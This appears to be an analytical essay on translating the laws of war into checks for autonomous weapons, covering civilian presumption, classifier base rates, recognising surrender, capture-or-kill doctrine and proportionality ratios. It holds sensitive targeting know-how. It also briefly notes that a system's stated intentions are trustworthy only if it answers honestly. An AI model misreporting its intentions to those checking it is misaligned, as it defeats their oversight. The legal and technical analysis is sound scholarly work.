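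The United States, which is not a party to the Protocol, said in its 2015 Law of War Manual that customary law contained no legal presumption of civilian status. In July 2023 the Department of Defense reversed this position and recognised a duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) called the change a mistake that could endanger both civilians and troops. Schmitt welcomed it in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), but acknowledged that the word "presumption" might make troops too cautious.

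The revised manual still allows an attack when some doubt remains, if the commander acts in good faith on the available information and takes feasible precautions to verify the target. How much doubt is too much depends on the circumstances, and armed forces have described the limit in different ways. A rules card for American troops in Iraq required "reasonable certainty", the British manual prohibits an attack when there is "substantial doubt", and the policy for American counterterrorism strikes required "near certainty". Just Security's *"Reasonable Certainty" vs "Near Certainty" in Military Targeting* argues that the law itself may approach "near certainty" in the situations that policy covered, although people often describe the policy as going well beyond the law.

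Schmitt thinks a single threshold is an oversimplification. In his view, an attacker may accept more uncertainty when the target is more valuable, and less when a mistake would cause more harm. The ICRC's 2009 guidance also makes the standard of doubt depend on circumstances, including the intelligence available, the urgency, and the likely harm to the attacking force or to protected people if the decision is wrong.

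A program could represent this with a variable threshold. Suppose hitting the target is worth V if it is military and costs C if it is civilian, and p is the probability that it is military. On average, the attack does more good than harm only if p × V > (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to:

p > C / (V + C)

If C is 9 and V is 1, the threshold is 90%. If V rises to 3, the threshold falls to 75%. Schmitt would also discount the value by the chance that the attack fails to achieve the desired effect. If destroying the target has a 50% chance of achieving that effect, V falls from 3 to 1.5 and the threshold rises to about 86%.

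The formula sets the threshold too low for very valuable targets. If V is 27, the threshold is 25%, so the machine could attack something that is three times as likely to be civilian as military. That is hard to reconcile with any presumption of civilian status. In its 2003 Galić judgment, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia said that nobody may attack a person without a reasonable belief that he is a combatant. Schmitt and two colleagues argued in 2016 that the presumption should apply at least where most of the evidence points to civilian status, or where the officer is not "fairly confident" that the target is lawful. A variable threshold therefore needs a minimum well above 50%.

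Robert Lawless, writing in the same Articles of War series, compares a squad leader in a fierce battle with a force watching one suspected militant from the air. The squad leader may have to act despite considerable doubt, because waiting could get his soldiers killed. The force watching from the air can usually wait, so it needs stronger evidence. Many autonomous weapons are closer to the second case. If a drone holds its fire and the enemy destroys it, its owner loses only equipment. Unless the weapon is protecting people, its designers have little reason to lower the threshold of evidence in an emergency.

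### Base rates

To apply a threshold, a program needs the probability that an object is military. This probability depends on both the score that a classifier (software that assigns objects to categories) gives the image and the base rate, which is the proportion of objects in the area that are military.

Suppose a classifier flags 95% of military objects and wrongly flags 2% of civilian ones. The table compares two areas, each with 1,000 objects.

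| | 20 military objects | 500 military objects |
|---|---|---|
| Military objects flagged | 19 | 475 |
| Civilian objects flagged | 19.6 | 10 |
| Probability that a flagged object is military | 49% | 98% |

The classifier is the same in both areas, but about half of the objects it flags in the first are civilian because that area has so many more civilian objects to misclassify. With a 95% threshold, the machine should attack none of the flagged objects in the first area, and it could attack those in the second if they pass the other tests. If its designers tuned it for a tank battle and left the base rate at 50%, it will calculate a 98% probability that a flagged object is military in the first area too, and about half of its attacks there will hit civilian objects. The same arithmetic applies to software that marks people as suspected fighters, as press reports say Israel's Lavender system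 does.

A high overall accuracy can hide this problem. The classifier classifies about 979 of the 1,000 objects in the first area correctly, an accuracy of 97.9%. A program that never flagged anything would score 98%, because it would be right about all 980 civilian objects. For a flag to be right 95% of the time in this area, the classifier could wrongly flag only one of the 980 civilian objects, a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%.

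The base rate also changes during a battle. If 15 of the 20 military objects leave or are destroyed, and new traffic keeps the total at 1,000, the probability that a flagged object is military falls from about half to about 19%, even though the software has not changed.

### A second look

A second look can help a great deal if its errors are independent of the first look's. It then confirms about 18 of the 19 military objects flagged the first time, but only 0.4 of the 19.6 civilian ones, so an object flagged twice has about a 98% probability of being military. However, the machine now misses two of the 20 military objects instead of one.

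If the second look repeats the errors of the first, the probability stays at 49%. Repeated errors are likely when a camera takes another picture a second later, because a combine harvester that looked like an armoured vehicle in the first image will probably look like one in the second. If half of the false alarms recur, the probability rises only to about 65%.

Using different kinds of sensors is more promising. In *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, Voss describes an analyst with a blurry image who requests a search for radio emissions from the same coordinates and compares them with data on military radars. A harvester may look like an armoured vehicle from above, but it does not emit military radar signals. The check can also work in reverse, when a military radar signal leads analysts to collect images that reveal a large apartment complex nearby. But two sensors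 can still produce the same error if both rely on the same outdated site record.

The program should multiply the evidence from two looks at an object only if testers have measured how often the two looks are both wrong. Testing each sensor separately gives its error rate but doesn't show whether the sensors make errors on the same objects.

### Deception and unfamiliar scenes

Error rates measured in tests may not hold in battle, and poor conditions have already caused trouble for Maven, the Pentagon's recognition software. Suppose dust and smoke reduce the classifier's detection rate from 95% to 60% and raise its false alarm rate from 2% to 10%. In the area with 20 military objects, the classifier now flags 12 of them and 98 civilian ones, so a flagged object is military only about 11% of the time. If the program still uses the old rates, it will calculate 49%. If the object is flagged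 on two looks and the program treats them as independent, it will calculate 98% and may attack.

An enemy can cause such errors deliberately by camouflaging its vehicles, which endangers civilians as well as protecting soldiers. If the classifier detects only 20% of the camouflaged vehicles, it flags 4 of the 20 military vehicles and still flags 19.6 civilian ones. The share of flagged objects that are military falls from 49% to 17%.

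Decoys lead the machine to flag objects that look military but are not. An inflatable tank in an empty field only wastes a missile, but one beside a farmhouse could attract fire that kills the family inside. An enemy can also observe which objects a weapon ignores and start to use them. Combatants must distinguish themselves from civilians, at least by carrying arms openly when they attack, but civilians keep their protection even if an enemy fails to do so.

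Enemy countermeasures are hard to include in a test, since the enemy can choose them after seeing how the weapon behaves. In its 2025 position paper, the ICRC says users must understand how darkness, weather and countermeasures affect the sensors, as they already must for guided bombs that depend on satellite signals or lasers. It considers an attack indiscriminate if the user activates the weapon without knowing which objects other than enemy vehicles could trigger a strike. A designer could help users meet that duty by specifying the conditions in which testers measured the error rates, and by programming the weapon not to fire outside them. The weapon would also need a way to detect changed conditions that does not rely on the classifier, because a deceived classifier may report high confidence.

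### Does the rule govern weapons or their use?

Wood argues that the principle of discrimination governs what people do with weapons, and that a machine with poor recognition may be lawful in one place and unlawful in another. He thinks critics of autonomous weapons misunderstand the principle when they argue, as they often do, that machines cannot distinguish civilians from combatants well enough to be lawful. A bomb cannot distinguish them at all, but it is still lawful to drop one on a military objective. The base-rate example supports his claim that lawfulness can depend on place, because the same classifier can be right about 98% of the objects it flags in one area and 49% in another.

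Wood then considers a hypothetical enemy command centre that usually contains five to ten civilians, such as cleaners and secretaries. He assumes that up to 20 civilian deaths would be proportionate. A bomb would kill everyone inside and pose a small risk to an office next door. A drone that recognises uniforms and weapons would kill the soldiers, but it would also kill three to five civilians because it would mistake mops for rifles and telephones for pistols. Wood concludes that using the drone is lawful, and that the duty to minimise harm makes using the bomb illegal unless there is an overriding military reason.

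The obvious objection is that the drone selects the secretary as a target, whereas the bomb kills her because she is near the target. An article in Just Security likewise separates the risk of mistakenly targeting civilians from the risk of incidental harm. Wood answers that the commander aims both weapons at the command centre. In his view, the drone is not an agent, so it cannot carry out an attack in the legal sense, and everything it does after activation is a process the commander started. He acknowledges that some scholars and, by his account, the International Criminal Court would consider even the bombing a breach of distinction.

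The ICRC agrees that the commander is the attacker. But it counts each selection as a separate attack, so in its view the commander has attacked the secretary. The ICRC also seeks a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because it insists on human assessment in context and nobody can assess a person whom a machine will select later.

The two positions lead to different specifications:

- Wood: Permitted(s, deploy w) → the user directs w at a military objective, and the expected civilian harm is not excessive
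- ICRC: Permitted(s, deploy w) → every person or object that w might strike will be a lawful target when w strikes

Wood's version also needs the duty to take precautions, which he uses to favour the drone. It does not specify how large the military objective may be. A command centre's walls mark its limits, but a commander might describe a whole district with soldiers in it as the objective, and the ban on treating a town as a single target would not rule out every such description. Wood requires that a weapon be predictable enough for its mission but gives no number that a programmer could use. His example also offers only two options. If the cleaners and secretaries go home at six, waiting until evening might save more of them than the drone would.

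The ICRC's version is unclear about small risks of error. Under it, an attack is indiscriminate if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger strikes. With 980 civilian vehicles and a 2% false-alarm rate, mistakes are practically certain, so the rule forbids the attack. With one civilian vehicle, the chance is 2%, and it is unclear whether the user could reasonably expect a mistake. No sensor has an error rate of zero, so somebody has to choose a limit on the risk even for weapons that attack only tanks. Another problem is that, in Wood's example, if the law bans the drone, the commander may still be able to use the bomb, which kills more civilians.

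A designer can draw on both positions by checking twice. Before activation, the program would estimate how many civilians or civilian objects the weapon is likely to select by mistake, and record this separately from incidental harm. During the mission, it would apply the confidence threshold to each target. Both checks are necessary because small risks add up. With two independent looks, a flagged object in the first area is military about 98% of the time, which passes a 95% threshold. But each patrol past 980 civilian vehicles produces about 0.4 false targets on average, so ten patrols through different traffic would produce about four.

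## Checking the principle of humanity

An enemy soldier stops being a lawful target when he surrenders or collapses, and even before then the law limits how an attacker may hurt him. Some of these limits are well suited to computer checks. For example, lawyers can compare a munition with the list of banned weapons years before anyone fires it. Surrender and wounds are much harder to check, because the machine has to keep looking for them until the last moment it can call off the attack. Lawyers also disagree about whether an attacker must spare a fighter whom soldiers could capture, and some critics hold that no check could make killing by a machine humane.

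### Banned weapons and unnecessary suffering

International law bans poison, expanding bullets, chemical and biological weapons, and lasers designed to blind. Many countries have also given up anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions by treaty. The ICRC applies these bans to autonomous weapons as it does to any others. A program can store the lawyers' conclusions in a table and look them up:

- Permitted(s, a) → Approved(means of a, use of a)

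A list of approved weapons is safer than a list of banned ones. If someone loads a new munition and forgets to update the list, a machine limited to approved weapons will not fire it, while one that only checks for banned weapons will treat it as lawful. Each entry needs to include both a weapon and a use, since the law restricts some weapons only in certain uses.

Several definitions depend on what a weapon is designed to do. The ban on blinding lasers covers those "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness to unenhanced vision", so a laser rangefinder that could damage an eye may still be lawful. No sensor can detect a designer's purpose, but lawyers can review the design documents once for each type of weapon. Software that learns in use could invalidate that review. If a machine learned that pointing its rangefinder at soldiers' eyes stopped them from shooting, it would be using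 an approved device as a banned one. The approval should therefore specify where the beam may point.

The general rule against unnecessary suffering covers weapons that no treaty names. In 1996 the International Court of Justice described such suffering as "harm greater than that unavoidable to achieve legitimate military objectives", as the ICRC recalls in its 2009 guidance. Whether harm is avoidable depends on the alternatives, so a formula has to compare weapons:

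- Unnecessary(w) ↔ some available weapon disables soldiers at least as reliably as w and causes less suffering

Suppose two munitions each disable 90% of the soldiers they hit, and doctors rate the suffering they cause at 4 and 7 on a scale of 10. The formula rejects the second because it causes more suffering without disabling more soldiers. If the second instead disables 95%, the formula no longer rejects it, and someone has to judge whether the extra five percentage points justify the extra suffering. The formula measures disabling rather than killing because the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 treated disabling as sufficient for the purposes of war.

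Article 35 concerns weapons "of a nature to" cause such suffering, a phrase that refers to the weapons' normal effects. One unusually painful wound from an ordinary bullet does not make the bullet unlawful. The comparison therefore needs data from many uses and should be part of the examination before the weapon enters service.

### Who is hors de combat

Article 41 gives a definition that looks easy to program:

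- HorsDeCombat(x, s) ↔ [InPower(x, s) ∨ Surrendering(x, s) ∨ Incapacitated(x, s)] ∧ ¬Hostile(x, s) ∧ ¬Escaping(x, s)

InPower(x, s) means that the person is in the enemy's power, for example as a prisoner. The predicates are the difficult part. Even if a camera detected every white flag, this would not establish whether the person holding one had surrendered, because according to the ICRC, France takes the flag as surrender and the United States takes it as a wish to negotiate.

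Majors William Biggerstaff and Caitlin Chiaramonte, who teach military law, explain the usual legal test for surrender in *The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones* (Articles of War, 2023). The burden is on the soldier to unambiguously express a genuine intention to surrender. Attackers do not have to presume that he has surrendered.

An unconscious man cannot be required to signal surrender. Article 41 protects the wounded if they can't defend themselves, whether or not they signal anything. The ICRC describes soldiers who lie unconscious, gesture incoherently because of unbearable pain, or move towards the enemy line to get medical care. A machine may mistake the last of these for an attack, and an unconscious man for a sniper lying still. The program therefore needs separate tests for surrender and incapacity. If a man's wave is too vague to count as surrender, the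 program should then test whether he is wounded, rather than classify him as a target.

Defining a clear signal as any signal that the classifier detects would protect fewer people from a weapon with a worse camera. This would contradict the Protocol, which protects anyone who "should be recognized" as hors de combat. The ICRC says that using anti-personnel weapons that cannot recognise surrender or helplessness may, depending on the circumstances, breach the ban on fighting so as to leave no survivors. It considers the risk greatest when a force uses such weapons in swarms. The decision to deploy these weapons may therefore break the law, separately from any particular strike.

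### Surrendering to an aircraft or drone

Lawyers also require that it be feasible for the other side to accept a surrender. Some have argued that nobody can surrender to an aircraft, because its crew cannot take prisoners. During the Iraq war that began in 2003, Apache helicopter pilots killed two insurgents who were trying to surrender, after receiving legal advice that people cannot surrender to an aircraft. If a programmer added Feasible(x, s) to the definition of surrender and followed this advice, nobody below an aircraft could meet the definition, so no signal could stop an attack.

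Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte prefer the more common view that feasibility depends on the circumstances. They compare a drone operator who can see a soldier, acknowledge his signal and lead him away to a single infantryman sent to escort prisoners. They think even an unarmed drone is enough. Their argument relies on the operator, though, and an autonomous weapon might have no radio link to one. Such a weapon can still hold its fire without taking custody of anyone, so a cautious designer would leave the feasibility condition out.

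Troops have surrendered to unmanned aircraft for decades. According to the historian James Rogers, quoted in 19FortyFive (2022), Iraqi soldiers in the 1991 Gulf War signalled their surrender to a drone after learning that a drone overhead meant incoming fire, and the United States sent a detachment to collect them.

Ukraine has a procedure for surrendering to a drone. In a video for its "I Want to Live" programme, a Russian soldier arranges a meeting point through a hotline, waits for a drone, keeps it in sight and raises both hands. The operator moves the drone up and down to acknowledge him, and he then follows it to Ukrainian soldiers. A designer could treat following this procedure as sufficient evidence of surrender, but not as a necessary condition, because soldiers who surrender without having seen the video have the same protection.

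Many surrenders do not follow this script:

- A Russian soldier named Anitin pleaded with a drone that was attacking his trench. A Ukrainian colonel saw the plea from a control centre and ordered his men to try to take him alive, according to DroneXL (2023).
- Another soldier put down his weapons and gestured when he saw an explosive drone approaching. The drone did not attack him, according to the Ukrainian brigade that operated it, whose account appears in DefenseMirror's *Russian Soldier Surrenders to Ukrainian FPV Drone* (2025).
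- In a video from October 2024, a soldier appears to throw pieces of metal at a drone before raising his hands and walking towards Ukrainian positions. Kyiv Post's *Left to Die, Russian Soldier Surrenders to Ukrainian UAV* describes the footage but could not verify it.

These accounts come largely from the side that took the prisoners, and successful surrenders are more likely to make the news than failed ones, but the accounts still contain useful test cases. A program might record the man's throwing of metal as a hostile act. If it kept that label for the whole encounter, it would attack him after he had raised his hands. Hostile(x, s) must therefore describe what he is doing now.

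A surrender also takes time. *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law*, by Jasutis, Mikova and Cernejute (DCAF), divides it into an attempt, a period in which the other side processes it, and completion. A program could store the current phase for each person. Otherwise, it might treat a surrendering man as a target again when he lowers his arms to climb over a wall while following a drone.

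Other weapons need that information too. Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte ask how a drone operator's unit would tell friendly forces that the people following the drone are hors de combat. If one weapon holds its fire but a second hasn't received that information, the second may kill them. Their own side may also attack them. Euromaidan Press' *Russian drone kills own soldier attempting to surrender to Ukraine* reports a Ukrainian military claim that a Russian drone dropped an explosive on a soldier before he could finish surrendering.

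Human soldiers do not always respect a surrender they can see. Human Rights Watch (2024) analysed drone footage of Russian forces executing Ukrainian soldiers who had clearly shown they wanted to surrender, and a separate video of two Russian soldiers killing three unarmed Ukrainians. A machine with a working surrender test would have no motive to do this, but a commander could switch the test off.

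### What a pause costs

When a signal is uncertain, a designer can make the weapon pause at any possible sign of surrender or injury, or make it continue unless the sign is clear. Suppose a weapon meets 200 enemy fighters, of whom 20 are surrendering or incapacitated and 180 are still fighting. With invented error rates, the results might be:

| Rule | Protected people attacked | Active fighters not attacked |
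|---|---|---|
| Pause at any possible sign | 1 of 20 | 54 of 180 |
| Require a clear sign | 8 of 20 | 2 of 180 |

Under the stricter requirement, the weapon kills seven more people whom the law may protect. The pause leaves 52 more fighters free to escape or shoot, and if one in ten of them later kills a soldier, about five soldiers die. If the weapon is a drone with no troops nearby, the only loss from a short pause may be battery power. Ten more seconds of observation might show that 45 of the 54 are still fighting, leaving nine.

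Fighters would adapt to a weapon that always pauses. If 160 of the 180 learned to raise a hand whenever they heard a drone, the weapon would be almost useless against them. The law prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which includes pretending to surrender, but a trick that only stops a machine might not breach that rule. Commanders would then want to require clearer signals, which would endanger people who were genuinely surrendering. A designer could instead let the machine keep watching and ask for confirmation, as the Ukrainian operators do, and allow an attack only if the person resumes fighting or tries to escape.

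A person may also surrender after launch. Suppose a missile flies for 20 seconds and can turn away until 4 seconds before impact. If a soldier raises his hands at a random moment during the flight, a program that checks only at launch will always miss the surrender, while one that checks until the missile can no longer turn away will miss it one time in five. No software can save him in those last 4 seconds, so the choice of weapon should account for this limit. A slower munition that can turn away later may be better for use against people.

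### Capture or kill

Part IX of the ICRC's 2009 guidance on direct participation in hostilities limits force against a lawful target to what is "actually necessary to accomplish a legitimate military purpose in the prevailing circumstances". This limit applies even when a fighter has not surrendered and is not wounded, but soldiers could easily capture him. The reasoning is that the law's failure to protect someone from attack does not give soldiers a right to kill him without further thought.

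One of the ICRC's examples is an unarmed civilian in a restaurant who uses a phone to send targeting information to an attacking air force. He is probably taking a direct part in hostilities. But if the side under attack firmly controls the area, its forces may be able to arrest him without extra risk to themselves or bystanders. The ICRC does not ask troops to accept additional risk to take an enemy alive, and it expects Part IX to make little difference in large battles.

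Some of the experts the ICRC consulted thought lethal force was lawful only where capture was impossible, while others denied any duty to capture. According to the ICRC, none of them claimed that attackers had to take greater risks to save an enemy's life, or that they could kill him where there was manifestly no military need.

Hays Parks, an American military lawyer, took part in most of the consultations but withdrew his support, then published a long attack on Part IX. Sean Watts summarises it in Articles of War's *Hays Parks and Direct Participation in Hostilities*. Parks argued that a person's status or conduct is enough to justify attacking him, with no separate test of necessity. He thought Part IX had imported ideas from human rights law and policing. Earlier drafts had also relied on Article 52's requirement of a definite military advantage, which Parks said applies only to objects.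 He also made a practical objection, based on the study of wounds, that even high-velocity rifle bullets often fail to stop a person, so a soldier who hesitates or uses less force may die.

Other experts withdrew too. Schmitt removed his name after reading the final draft, though he praised much of the document in *The Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2010).

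The two readings give different constraints on the same action:

- Parks: Permitted(s, kill x) → Target(x, s) ∧ ¬HorsDeCombat(x, s)
- Part IX: Permitted(s, kill x) → Target(x, s) ∧ ¬HorsDeCombat(x, s) ∧ no available option would achieve the same purpose with less harm to x and no extra risk to others

*The Power to Kill or Capture Enemy Combatants* (Goodman, 2013) offers a useful test case. After clearing a town, a platoon finds an enemy fighter at the bottom of a well with a handgun, no food and no rope. The platoon has plenty of time, but its commander orders three grenades dropped down the well.

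| Situation | Parks | Part IX |
|---|---|---|
| The platoon has time to wait | Permitted | Forbidden |
| The platoon must leave at once to join a battle, and nobody can guard him | Permitted | Permitted |
| The soldiers want to save their energy for tomorrow | Permitted | Depends on whether inconvenience counts as a military reason |

The Part IX constraint also needs a tolerance. If grenades have a 99% chance of putting the man out of action and waiting has a 98% chance, a literal formula would permit the grenades because waiting achieves slightly less. Goodman would prohibit only killing that is "manifestly unnecessary", which suggests ignoring such small differences but gives no threshold.

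Goodman reaches a conclusion close to Part IX with a different argument. He argues that the countries that negotiated Additional Protocol I accepted limits on killing combatants in Articles 35 and 41, and that completely defenceless combatants at the enemy's mercy are hors de combat even if they have not surrendered. Another of his test cases is a commander whom special forces surprise in the shower. If he is already in their power, InPower(x, s) is true and both constraints protect him, so much of the disagreement is then about what InPower means.

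A drone cannot arrest the man in the restaurant. If its list of options contains only actions it can take by itself, capture is never available, and both constraints permit a strike. But if the list includes calling the local police, the Part IX constraint may prohibit the same strike. The longer list represents the guidance better, because the guidance considers what a government's armed forces or police could do. Parks's warning about hesitation matters less when the attacker is a machine, unless soldiers are relying on the machine to protect them.

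### The Martens clause and human dignity

The Martens clause, from a Hague convention of 1899, is the most open-ended appeal to humanity in this area of law. Delegates had failed to agree on how to treat civilians who took up arms against an occupying army. They compromised on a clause under which custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" would still protect people in cases the written rules did not cover. Additional Protocol I repeats the clause. The ICRC takes it as a reminder that conduct is not necessarily lawful just because no treaty prohibits it.

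The clause is awkward to program because, in the deontic logic described earlier, an action is permitted whenever no rule forbids it. A program that contains only the written rules will conclude that anything they don't forbid is permitted, which is the inference the clause is meant to prevent. Adding a predicate such as ConsistentWithHumanity(a) would not help unless someone could say how to evaluate it.

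Some critics of autonomous weapons think nobody can check the principle of humanity. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on extrajudicial killings, argued in 2013 that a human being should deliberate before a person is killed, and that machines without morality or mortality should not hold the power of life and death. The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that killing without human judgement is arbitrary, and compared it to replacing a judge with an automatic process. In their view, the victim suffers an indignity even if a human would have made the same choice. Ulgen, in *Technological Innovations and the Changing Character of Warfare*, makes the related legal argument that the treaties are based on the assumption that people will exercise judgement, reasoning and discretion, and that a person who only flips an on/off switch exercises none of these.

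A better formula cannot answer this objection, because the critics object to who applies the formula. A designer could write their demand as a constraint:

- Permitted(s, attack x) → a person has considered whether to attack x

But if x must be a particular individual, the constraint amounts to a ban on using autonomous weapons against people.

Defenders of the weapons reply that victims' main interest is in staying alive. If machines killed fewer surrendering people than human soldiers do, more of them would die under a rule requiring human deliberation. This is a reason to weigh dignity against other things, but it doesn't make dignity irrelevant, and it depends on a level of performance that nobody has demonstrated.

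Another reply is that artillery crews have long killed soldiers they never saw. Critics can answer that a gun crew at least chooses a place and a moment. But a commander who activates a weapon for ten minutes around an enemy command post also chooses both, and if the weapon is only a tool, as Wood holds, that commander has made the decision to kill. The disagreement is then about how much a person has to know about those who will die. A commander who sends the same weapon to patrol a district for a week knows far less about them.

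Lawyers also disagree about whether the Martens clause can make a weapon unlawful by itself or only helps them interpret other rules. The ICRC left the clause and the ethical objections outside the scope of its 2025 position paper.

### Programming the doctrine of double effect

Reasons can matter morally even when the results are the same. The doctrine of double effect, an old principle in ethics, permits some harmful actions if the harm is only a side effect. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, turned it into logic that a theorem prover can check. Their work concerns autonomous systems in general. They set out five conditions:

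1. The action is not forbidden.
2. Its benefits exceed its harms by more than some positive amount, γ.
3. The agent intends good effects and no bad ones.
4. The bad effects are not a means to the good ones.
5. The agent would prefer not to be in a situation that requires the action.

They left the last condition out of the formal version because it requires difficult reasoning about hypothetical situations.

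To define a means, they remove everything that refers to the people and objects involved in the bad effect, and check whether the good effect still follows. They tested this on two standard thought experiments in which a runaway trolley will kill two people unless the agent acts. In one, the agent can switch the trolley to another track, where it will kill one person. In the other, the agent can stop it by pushing a person in front of it. The switch would still save the two people if nobody were on the other track, but the trolley would kill them if there were nobody to push, so only the pushed person is used as a means.

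The system proved that switching the trolley satisfies the four formal conditions and that pushing the person violates the fourth. Checking the conditions on prohibition and intention took 0.57 seconds for both cases together. The proof about means took 0.49 seconds for the switch and 0.055 seconds for the push. A computer can therefore apply the definitions to a small, fully described problem of about 40 formulas. The programmers supplied the obligation to save the two people, and the system derived the agent's intentions from it.

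A model that predicts harm cannot make such distinctions. Suppose that destroying either of two radar stations would bring the same advantage and kill two people in a neighbouring house. A planner chooses one station because he wants the family living next to it dead. Every test of harm and advantage gives the two strikes the same score, but his choice violates the third condition.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord explain why a program cannot infer an agent's intentions from a list of what it values. Most people would value winning a million dollars, but few intend to win it, because they know it is out of reach. Similarly, suppose two self-driving cars each have to hit a person or a dog, and both hit the dog. One of them has learned to like killing dogs, so only the other complies with the doctrine of double effect. A checker therefore needs access to the system's intentions, which means it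 cannot verify a black box. Asking the system what it intends works only if it answers honestly.

Even full access to a weapon's software might not be enough. In the radar example, the software would contain the goal "station out of action" but nothing about the planner's hatred of the family, so the machine would pass the test even though the person using it would not.

The definition of a means also works poorly for ordinary combat. Suppose an attack has the good effect of putting an enemy soldier out of action and the bad effect of killing him. Removing him from the model removes both effects, so the test may classify his death as the means even if the attacker wanted only to disable him. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that their definition becomes unintuitive when both effects involve the same object. If a designer counted every death as a bad effect, the doctrine could rule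 out attacks on soldiers that IHL allows.

The formal version cannot represent uncertainty, so it cannot take into account a 70% chance that a person is surrendering. It also treats an agent as having no bad intentions if the system fails to prove otherwise. A proof can fail because information is missing or because the search runs out of time, and for some questions in this kind of logic, no procedure is certain to finish. A designer who used this test in a weapon would have to make the weapon hold its fire in those cases.

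## Checking the principle of proportionality

A strike aimed at a lawful target must still pass the proportionality test, which Kwik and colleagues write as IH/MA ≤ k, where IH is incidental harm, MA is military advantage and k is the limit on their ratio. The calculation is simple once the machine has these three numbers, but the law does not provide them. However accurately an effects model predicts deaths, someone still has to decide how much destroying a rocket launcher is worth, how a broken leg compares with a death, and how much harm is too much for a given advantage.

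### The launcher and three limits

In the earlier farmhouse example, suppose a designer assigns a military advantage of 10 to destroying the launcher. An attack with a 0.9 chance of success then has an expected advantage of 9. For now, the only harm that counts is expected deaths.

| Action | MA | IH | IH/MA | k = 0.01 | k = 0.05 | k = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack now | 9 | 1.0 | 0.111 | Fails | Fails | Passes |
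| Wait an hour | 6 | 0.1 | 0.017 | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Attack now with smaller effect | 7 | 0.3 | 0.043 | Fails | Passes | Passes |

A limit of 0.15 allows all three attacks, 0.05 rules out only the immediate attack with the large munition, and 0.01 rules out all three, so the machine must hold its fire.

The machine also has to choose among the attacks that pass. Since every improvement in the chance of success costs additional lives, any ranking implies an exchange rate between lives and advantage. The best option depends on how many expected deaths the designer would accept for one extra unit of advantage:

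| Deaths accepted per extra unit of advantage | Best option |
|---|---|
| Less than 0.017 | No attack |
| 0.017 to 0.20 | Wait an hour |
| 0.20 to 0.35 | Attack now with smaller effect |
| More than 0.35 | Attack now |

This exchange rate is different from k, which limits the average number of deaths per unit of military advantage. A designer who would accept at most 0.15 deaths for each extra unit should prefer waiting, but a limit of k = 0.15 also permits the large munition. Compared with the small munition, the large one brings 2 more units of advantage and 0.7 more deaths, or 0.35 per extra unit. It passes because the earlier units involve fewer deaths each, which lowers the average. If the program then ranks the permitted attacks by military advantage, and no other test has removed the large munition, it will choose the most dangerous option.

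The duty to take precautions has to cover this case. The ICRC treats that duty as a separate condition in its report on a meeting of experts about proportionality, so a ratio below k does not make the immediate attack lawful if waiting an hour is feasible and would achieve enough.

### What the launcher is worth

The advantage of 10 was arbitrary. If the designer had written 100, every ratio would be ten times smaller, and a limit of 0.015 would have the same effect as 0.15 does now. So the limit k has no meaning until someone fixes the scale for advantage.

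If V is the value of destroying the target, k × V is the number of expected civilian deaths the program would allow for an attack certain to destroy it. With V = 10, the three limits in the table correspond to 0.1, 0.5 and 1.5 deaths per launcher. These figures can be compared with each attack's expected deaths divided by its chance of success, which is 1.11 for attacking now, 0.17 for waiting and 0.43 for the smaller munition.

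Lawyers' approval of k, the legal limit, does very little to constrain the program if an officer can still change V. With k = 0.05 and a launcher valued at 10, the program accepts 0.5 deaths per launcher and rejects the immediate attack. If the officer raises the launcher's value to 25, the program accepts 1.25 deaths and allows the attack, even though k has not changed.

A designer could avoid this with a list that sets a maximum number of expected deaths for each type of enemy equipment. Lawyers can review such a list quickly and object to any line. But two launchers of the same type can differ greatly in military value. One that has run out of rockets may have little value until it is resupplied, while another may be the only launcher within range of an airfield. The Protocol's test depends on the advantage anticipated from the particular attack, so a list by type can only be a starting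 point.

The value of destroying the launcher also depends on when it is destroyed. In the table, waiting has an advantage of 6 because the launcher may leave within the hour, but this figure doesn't account for what the launcher may do before then. Suppose half the value of destroying it lies in preventing a salvo that its crew will fire within the hour. Waiting can then bring an advantage of at most 5, and with a 0.6 chance of success the expected advantage is 3. The ratio for waiting doubles to 0.033, which is still within a limit of 0.05. But its advantage is now less than half that of the smaller munition, and a commander could reasonably say that waiting is not a feasible precaution.

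### What counts as harm

Article 51 lists death, injury and damage to civilian objects, "or a combination thereof", but gives no rule for combining them. Suppose the machine would also seriously injure 3 people on average if it attacks now, 0.2 if it waits, and 1 if it uses the smaller munition. The designer has to decide what fraction of a death an injury counts as.

| Weight of an injury | Attack now | Wait an hour | Smaller effect |
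|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 | 0.017 | 0.043 |
| 0.1 | 0.144 | 0.020 | 0.057 |
| 0.5 | 0.278 | 0.033 | 0.114 |

The weight the program gives to injuries can determine whether an attack passes, though few people would think to question it. With a limit of 0.05, the smaller munition passes if the program ignores injuries and fails if it counts each one as a tenth of a death. With a limit of 0.15, the immediate attack passes if each injury counts as a tenth of a death and fails if each counts as half a death.

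Other comparisons are even harder. Zurek and colleagues ask how much worse it is to destroy a museum with all its art than a hotel with civilians inside. They describe commanders' preferences as individual, dependent on circumstances and only partially ordered, which means that a commander may rank neither of two options above the other and still deny that they are equally bad. A program that assigns every result a number has to rank every pair, including those the commander leaves unranked.

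### Limits set by commanders

The simplest source for such a number is an order. For years, the United States used a non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the highest number of expected civilian deaths that a commander could accept in a strike without asking a superior. According to Dorsey, some cut-offs were zero, and in the campaign against the Islamic State they varied with the type of target and how built-up the area was. Press and other reports put the cut-off at 30 for the Iraq war that began in 2003. The Pentagon had dropped the cut-off from its doctrine by 2018, calling it ineffective.

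As a formula, the cut-off N is a rule about who decides:

- DecidesAlone(commander, a) → IH(a) ≤ N

The formula contains no term for military advantage. With N = 30, the commander could decide alone on an attack expected to kill 29 people, whether the target was an army headquarters or an empty lorry. That was tolerable because the commander still had to judge proportionality. The American military lawyer Geoffrey Corn, whom Dorsey cites, explains that the cut-offs were meant to send difficult decisions up the chain of command, not to define lawful harm.

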